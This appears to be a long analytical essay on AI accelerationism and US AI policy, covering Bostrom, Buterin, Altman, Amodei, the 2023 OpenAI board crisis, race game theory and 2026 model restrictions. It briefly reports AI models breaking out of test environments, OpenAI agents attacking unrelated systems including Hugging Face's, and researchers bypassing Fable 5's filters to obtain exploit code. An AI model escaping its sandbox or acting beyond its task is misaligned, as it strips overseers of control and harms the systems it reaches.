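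The model also overstates the harm of waiting. It sets everyone's chance of dying each year at one in 40, because people have 40 years left on average. With 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people with 40 years left are young and unlikely to die soon. In his table, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, waiting becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 19 per cent. With the real death rate, that threshold would be about 6 per cent.

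The surgical comparison is also weak because a patient consents to the operation, while a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk without asking them. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. If AI added 20 years to each life, an old man with six years left would gain on average if the risk were below 77 per cent, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if it were below 22 per cent. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old and the sick can't wait. He also accepts that effective anti-ageing treatment from ordinary medicine could justify a delay of decades, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatment is.

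His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach general AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers would learn most during that pause, since they could study the real system and use it to help them. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into secret military programmes, let chips pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes, or never end. The leading company could avoid some of these dangers by using its lead to run extra tests, but he notes that such leads now last only a few months.

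Accelerationists can use the first half of this advice from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and their opponents can use the second. But the paper does not settle what humanity should do, because it leaves out future generations, who dominated Bostrom's argument in 2003. Some readers objected to this omission on LessWrong, and the reply was that the paper did not defend counting only existing people as "the correct stance".

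### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has been enormously good for people and that delaying most of it does harm. But he thought AI was different, because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans, and he considered extinction a real possibility. He was just as worried that fear of AI would lead governments to put one company or agency in charge of it. His alternative was d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

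Buterin mainly argues that the balance between attack and defence shapes politics. People can live in small self-governing groups where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but where attack is easy they need a strong ruler to protect them, or end up with one anyway. He therefore wants people to develop technologies faster if they protect people without giving anyone power over others. His examples include software that programmers can mathematically prove free of certain faults, systems that let users with opposing views correct false posts, and better ventilation to limit the spread of disease.

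Ventilation shows how this differs from an ordinary race between attackers and defenders. If each person with a new virus would infect three others, filters and ultraviolet lamps that stop 70 per cent of infections cut that number to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out instead of growing. The filters don't have to be designed for a particular virus, so they work from the first day, before anyone has made a vaccine.

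Andreessen also wants AI for defence, but he sees no conflict between that and building everything else as fast as possible. Buterin wants the defences to come first. In January 2025, in "d/acc: one year later", he discussed what governments should do if superintelligence might be only a few years away. He preferred legal liability for people who use, deploy or build AI. If that proved too weak, he suggested fitting industrial AI chips with a control that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies. Each authorisation would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could not shut down some chips and leave others running.

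That July he replied to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligent AI kills humanity with biological weapons. Buterin thought *AI 2027* assumed that attackers' abilities would improve greatly while everyone else's defences barely changed. He argued that if AI could cure ageing within a few years, as in the scenario, it could also help build strong protection against disease. He still thought slower progress towards superintelligence would be safer.

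Critics from the accelerationist side dislike Buterin's emergency brake. Anyone who can switch off the world's AI chips holds great power, even if the switch is crude, and governments that agreed to it for one purpose might use it for others. Buterin's design limits favouritism, but it doesn't prevent a bad decision that applies to everyone. It also works only if all the main chipmakers and their governments take part.

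People who fear AI more than Buterin does doubt that filters and secure software would hold back a mind much cleverer than the people who installed them, since it could look for a weakness they had overlooked or persuade somebody to let it in. Physical defences also take longer to deploy than AI does. A company can copy a new model to thousands of machines in an afternoon, but fitting air filters in every school takes years. Buterin can answer that the delay is a reason to begin now, and that the filters would be worth having for influenza anyway.

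It is also hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them or an attacker exploit them, and virologists who study how a virus might become more infectious can end up creating one that is. Technologies that are clearly defensive still need funding. Clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through, so no single passenger has much reason to pay for it, and markets supply too little of it. Buterin, who has given large sums to such projects, has long worked on ways for communities to fund shared goods without a central government. None of these methods has yet raised anything close to the amount invested in AI.

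## What AI company leaders said and did about speed, 2021 to 2026

Sam Altman predicted abundance two years before Marc Andreessen did, but he thought the country would need a new tax to share it. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, which would make goods cheaper. He imagined the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after ten years.

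Because the owners of companies and land would gain most, Altman proposed taxing both at 2.5 per cent of their value each year and dividing the proceeds among all adult Americans. Large companies would pay in shares. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax would reduce their value by 15 per cent, leaving a total of $136 trillion. The tax would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

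Altman was a determinist about technology and called the revolution "unstoppable", but he thought policy could change who benefited, and warned that most people would end up worse off if it did not adapt. Unlike the older libertarians, he did not object to redistribution. He shared some of their distrust of voters, however, and suggested a constitutional amendment to stop people from voting themselves ever larger payments.

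Later proposals from Altman's company were more modest than his original tax, which would have taken more than a fifth of a company's shares within ten years. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and a public wealth fund (Fortune, 2026). By June, industry sources expected AI companies to donate perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of their equity to such a fund (Fortune, 2026).

### Three later visions

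In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He kept Vernor Vinge's word "Singularity" but rejected the idea of a sudden break. He thought people would get used to each new wonder and soon expect the next, so the change would feel smooth. He wanted researchers to work out how to make superintelligence do what people want, and companies then to make it cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused him of trying to reassure readers when the default outcome was "for everything to be not fine".

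Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, took the title of his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" from a Richard Brautigan poem that the poet's friends handed out in San Francisco in 1967. The poem describes a "cybernetic meadow" where animals and computers live in harmony and people no longer have to work, though some readers think it is ironic. Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He did not expect this to happen instantly, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials are slow, and some problems need data that nobody has collected.

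Amodei also rejected the central political hope of the Californian Ideology. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy, and wanted democratic countries to get ahead and stay ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Amodei now takes this as a reason to slow the technology down. Nick Land had made the same complaint about slow deliberation, but took it as a reason to give up on political control.

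Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came closest to Stewart Brand's idea of tools for individuals. In "Personal Superintelligence", a short letter of July 2025, he promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He said his rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole". That is an unkind description of Altman's dividend, but depending on whoever controls the payment is a real weakness. Meta's users would also depend on Meta. Zuckerberg expected them to reach their AI through devices such as smart glasses, which Meta sells, and he said the company would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to run.

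All three men wrote as if somebody was going to build very powerful AI, but they disagreed about what should happen next. Even Zuckerberg left a good deal open, since he thought the rest of the decade would determine whether superintelligence empowered people or replaced them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) goes further and finds fatalism on every side of the AI debate, among people who fear extinction and critics of present harms as well as accelerationists. This is an overstatement. One of the paper's three main texts comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which asks governments for an "off switch" and would have no reason to do so if it thought AI couldn't be stopped.

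### Measuring what they wrote

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure this kind of writing. He defines the doctrine as too much trust in technology as the superior way to solve complex social problems, and counts the Californian Ideology and e/acc as expressions of it. He listed 19 powerful people in AI, mostly company heads and investors, and picked the seven who had written most about AI's effects on society. He chose two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had written nothing long enough to qualify.

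Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that supported or contradicted the doctrine, counted them per 1,000 words and gave double weight to the strongest kinds. He combined the totals into two scores:

adherence = supporting points − opposing points

balance = smaller of the two ÷ their sum

A text with 10 supporting and 5 opposing points, for example, has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A balance of zero means the text is completely one-sided, and one half is the maximum.

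The average text moderately supported the doctrine, but support varied widely between authors. Andreessen's two essays were among the most one-sided in its favour. A 2023 speech by Amodei on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against it, and Pérez-Urbina classed "Machines of Loving Grace" as "benign techno-optimism", which combines great hopes with doubts that technology can cure everything. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable source of progress. Andreessen acknowledged no risks in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In the other 13 texts, the authors acknowledged a risk and then explained it away, justified it or offered a technical remedy.

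The scoring biases the result somewhat. An author who proposes a technical fix for a danger earns two points for the doctrine, even if the fix is the right one, and an author who argues against a criticism earns one, even if the criticism is wrong. Amodei's speech and essay also score differently partly because he gave the speech at an AI safety summit and wrote the essay about AI's benefits.

Pérez-Urbina also reports that enthusiasm rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious faith in technology are from after the release. However, ten of all 14 texts are from after the release, so chance alone would put three or four of them in the top five. Only two authors, Sundar Pichai of Google and the investor Vinod Khosla, have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after. Both became much more enthusiastic, which suggests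 a change, but two people are a small sample. Altman's testimony to Congress is better evidence of a change. In 2023 he asked senators to create an agency to license powerful models, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI was still legally a charity that controlled a company, and its directors owed their duty to the charity's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. The board said, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in his leadership. Four directors voted to remove him: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The other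 director, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, was removed as chairman and resigned that evening.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused, and it appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive on Sunday night. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

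By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only member kept from the old one.

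Many commentators described these five days as a victory for accelerationists over effective altruists. The known facts partly support this reading. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist causes, and McCauley had been a trustee of one of the movement's main charities. A few weeks earlier, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman had complained to her about it and tried to get her off the board. Shear had said he wanted AI development to slow down sharply.

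This reading explains the dismissal itself less well. D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties to effective altruism, and the board needed their votes. Shear, who had good reason to welcome a stand for safety, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board to investigate reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer,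 who was not an effective altruist either.

Safety still mattered indirectly, because a board can't do its job of keeping a dangerous technology safe if it doubts what the chief executive tells it. The directors could have made that argument in public, with examples, but they said almost nothing while Altman's supporters spoke out.

The staff letter is poor evidence that OpenAI's employees were accelerationists. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year. The sale would make many employees rich, and it was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Some employees were also loyal to him, angry at the board's silence or afraid to be the only one on their team not to sign. Nobody can separate these motives now, but a threat from nearly every employee, backed by Microsoft's money, was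 enough to defeat directors who had the legal power to fire anyone. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

### "Someone worse will"

Company leaders who fear AI usually justify building it by saying that if they don't, someone worse will. Altman had made this argument about Google when he proposed OpenAI to Musk. The two tables below use illustrative scores to show when the argument works. Each cell gives company A's score, then company B's, and higher is better.

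| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

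Now suppose racing risks a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, and this risk takes 2 points off both scores whenever anybody races.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each company expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to break the agreement, because it now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. But if each expects the other to race, holding back alone still lowers a company's score from 0 to −1. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the companies can get stuck racing even though both would do better by holding back.

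The companies' choice depends first on how large they believe the danger is. If it subtracts less than 1 point, the first table applies, which is roughly how Andreessen sees their situation. The choice also depends on trust, because in the second table A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Promises to slow down therefore need inspectors, and a company would want its rivals to admit them as well.

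People who say "someone worse" are also scoring how bad it would be to lose. It may make little difference which of two American companies wins, but many American leaders think that losing to China would be a disaster. If A's score for stopping while B races falls from −1 to −5, A should hold back only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that B will too. The US government could also bind all American companies, whereas the United States and China would have to check on each other. But who wins matters only if the winner can control what it has built. The more likely a superintelligence is to escape its makers' control, the less it matters whether they are American or Chinese, and the closer the race with China comes to the second table.

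The second table also assumes that two racers are exactly as dangerous as one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company makes the race safer. Anthropic, he says, can develop safety methods that others copy, attract staff who care about such methods and so push rivals to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If A's presence halves the danger, A gets 1 by racing against B and loses 2 points by leaving, instead of 1. But another competitor may push everyone to cut corners. If a second racer doubles the danger, both get −2, and A does better by quitting even if B carries on.

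### A resignation and two essays

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such important decisions alone. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

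Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so his warning was a prediction of what pressure would do. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. In terms of the tables, he suspected his colleagues of underestimating the chance that others would hold back.

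Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. He and Coxon disagree about whether working there reduces the risk.

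Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays calling for one. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

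He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with almost as much access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step needs governments because some agreements between competitors to slow down could be illegal.

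In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei still described halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

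Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is probably so short because research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

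Waiting periods delay progress more than a single late start does, because they slow every round of self-improvement. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These figures come from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the longer delays are. The comparison with a single late start is more reliable than the exact figures, because the wait recurs with each model.

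Critics who fear AI were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second, he said 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If six more generations of models lie ahead, as he supposes, six 14-day waits add up to only twelve weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

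Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading proves little, but the rise doesn't suggest that shareholders saw the slowdown as a serious loss. Some accelerationists may also welcome the slowdown. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summed up his case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Anyone who wants rapid progress has reason to fear a disaster that would lead governments to stop AI for decades.

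Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even one extra year would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or export controls on chips held it back.

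## Accelerationists and American AI policy, 2024 to 2026

When Amodei asked for a law to slow AI companies down, accelerationists had been fighting such laws for almost three years. They opposed licences for AI models and wanted one light set of federal rules to replace the states' differing rules. They won most of these fights until the spring of 2026, when a model that could find weaknesses in the world's software alarmed the administration they had helped to elect.

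### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

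Andreessen Horowitz rallied start-ups against the bill, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it too. The firm argued that nobody who releases an open model can control how others use it, so liability would end open models. Some opponents also exaggerated the risk that founders could go to prison. An early version made developers certify their plans under penalty of perjury, which would have exposed them to prosecution for lying to the state but not for honest mistakes. Wiener removed the perjury clause and a planned new agency in August. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

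People did not take the sides that their other opinions would suggest. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would have had to obey it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, opposed it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Accelerationists celebrated, though his objections differed from theirs. He said that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. Exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The veto had therefore delayed compulsory disclosure by only a year, though SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown rule. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act,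 in December 2025.

### Backing Trump

In July 2024, while California's legislature was still debating SB 1047, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump for president. One of their complaints was President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

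The two investors had just had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in New Jersey. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Masnick (2026) quotes them reading out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order". Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a Chinese victory would be worse. Horowitz agreed. He compared making rules in advance to banning cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and can't be controlled.

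Horowitz was less committed to Trump than the podcast suggested. In October he told his staff that he would also donate to support Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate and a friend of his.

### What they won in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, directing officials to remove policies that hindered American leadership in AI and to write a plan within 180 days.

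David Sacks, the *All-In* host whom Trump had chosen as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, helped write it. Sacks worked for the government part-time and stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Ethics waivers let him advise on AI while he still had some money in the industry. Basu sums up the agenda Sacks built as moving fast, clearing away regulation and treating China rather than catastrophe as the main threat.

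The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, with three more executive orders. *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's note, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan encouraged open models and faster permits for data centres, and it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. Accelerationists had asked for all of this, but the plan also recommended that federal experts test the most advanced models for dangers to national security and that the government fund research into how such models work.

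The administration also intervened in the industry. One of the July orders required agencies to buy only politically neutral language models, which gives officials some influence over the output of companies' products. In December 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell one of its better chips, the H200, to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Sacks had argued that selling American chips abroad would make other countries dependent on American technology. That is a reasonable commercial strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that safety rules are too dangerous because China might catch up.

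### The fight over state laws

The policy accelerationists wanted most was pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. A start-up that sells software in every state has to either follow the strictest of fifty sets of rules or make different versions of its product. But Congress had not passed a general AI law, so cancelling the states' laws would have left very little in their place.

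In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ban on enforcing most state AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted against the bill because of it. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day or so. Early on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Cruz voted with the majority. His side had already lost and had no reason to go on record supporting the ban, so the vote exaggerates how united senators were. But it shows that the accelerationists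 could not keep even the Republicans behind the ban, many of whom cared about child safety, musicians and the rights of states.

Supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it he set up a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress that would leave states free to protect children.

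A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and few federal statutes covered AI. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The firm also described a new bipartisan draft bill that would override some state laws for a limited time and set federal rules in exchange. States continued to legislate on AI in the meantime.

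### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Sacks left his White House post in late March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Basu reports that Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and another *All-In* host, David Friedberg, sit on the same council. The policy Sacks had built faced its first serious test a few weeks after he left.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. According to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about it. The White House then stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive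 order* (Kahn, 2026) calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model.

Officials spent weeks arguing over a general rule. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for new medicines, in which the government reviews tests before a company may sell the product. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Officials settled on a much milder draft, which let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it.

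Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. Some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington when he called off the ceremony. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the night before. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

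Sacks had attended briefings on the draft earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to Kahn, who cites Politico, he later told Trump that a voluntary review would work as a licence in practice and that a future president could easily make it compulsory. Within a month of this warning, voluntary review was working as a licence in practice under Trump.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted more than the draft offered. In the same week, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules and chose the questions, so the exact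 figures may not be reliable, but other polls found that most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June without a ceremony. It directs security agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks, to get the model early.

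The order's 30 days end on the day the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports mostly described them as the last month before a public release. If those partners then have the model for a month before it is released publicly, the government first sees it two months before the public does.

Accounts differ on who won. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period, keeping the process voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory, and limiting it to advanced models. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* calls the order a victory for Wiles and Bessent, who revived it over Sacks's resistance, and says that little changed apart from the number of days. WIRED also writes that the May draft would have required companies to hand over their models, but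 Kahn and Axios both describe that draft as voluntary. If they are right, Sacks preserved a voluntary process rather than introducing one, and his main gain was the change from 90 days to 30.

Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a sentence saying that nothing "in this section shall be construed to authorize the creation of a mandatory" licence or permit for new models. The sentence prevents officials from using that section of the order to set up a licensing system, but it does not take away any power they already have under other laws.

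Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but thought the order gave the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" it against a company it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

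### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters.

Three days later, the government sent Anthropic a directive under export-control powers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Masnick's claim that the government forced Anthropic to shut them down is therefore right about the effect, although the directive did not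 apply to American users.

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. They had found a way round Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that older and weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in making the report look minor, but if its comparison is accurate, taking Fable off the market did little to protect anyone from that technique.

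On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 18 days of restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

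Anthropic also trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help them. It asked for these arrangements to become "strong regulation" that applied to all its competitors. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce" and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult if the government could turn off its products at any time.

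Before that dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. Government experts tested the model for about two weeks, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. Sam Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks but gave no details, Fortune (2026) reported.

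A White House official denied to Mills that the government had cleared the release, saying "No such permission is required or granted." That is legally correct, since OpenAI could have refused the government's request. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which, according to Politico, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It is hard to refuse the government's request when the government can follow it with an order. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* (2026) said that working with the government no longer seemed "all that voluntary", and that the framework Trump had ordered did not exist yet.

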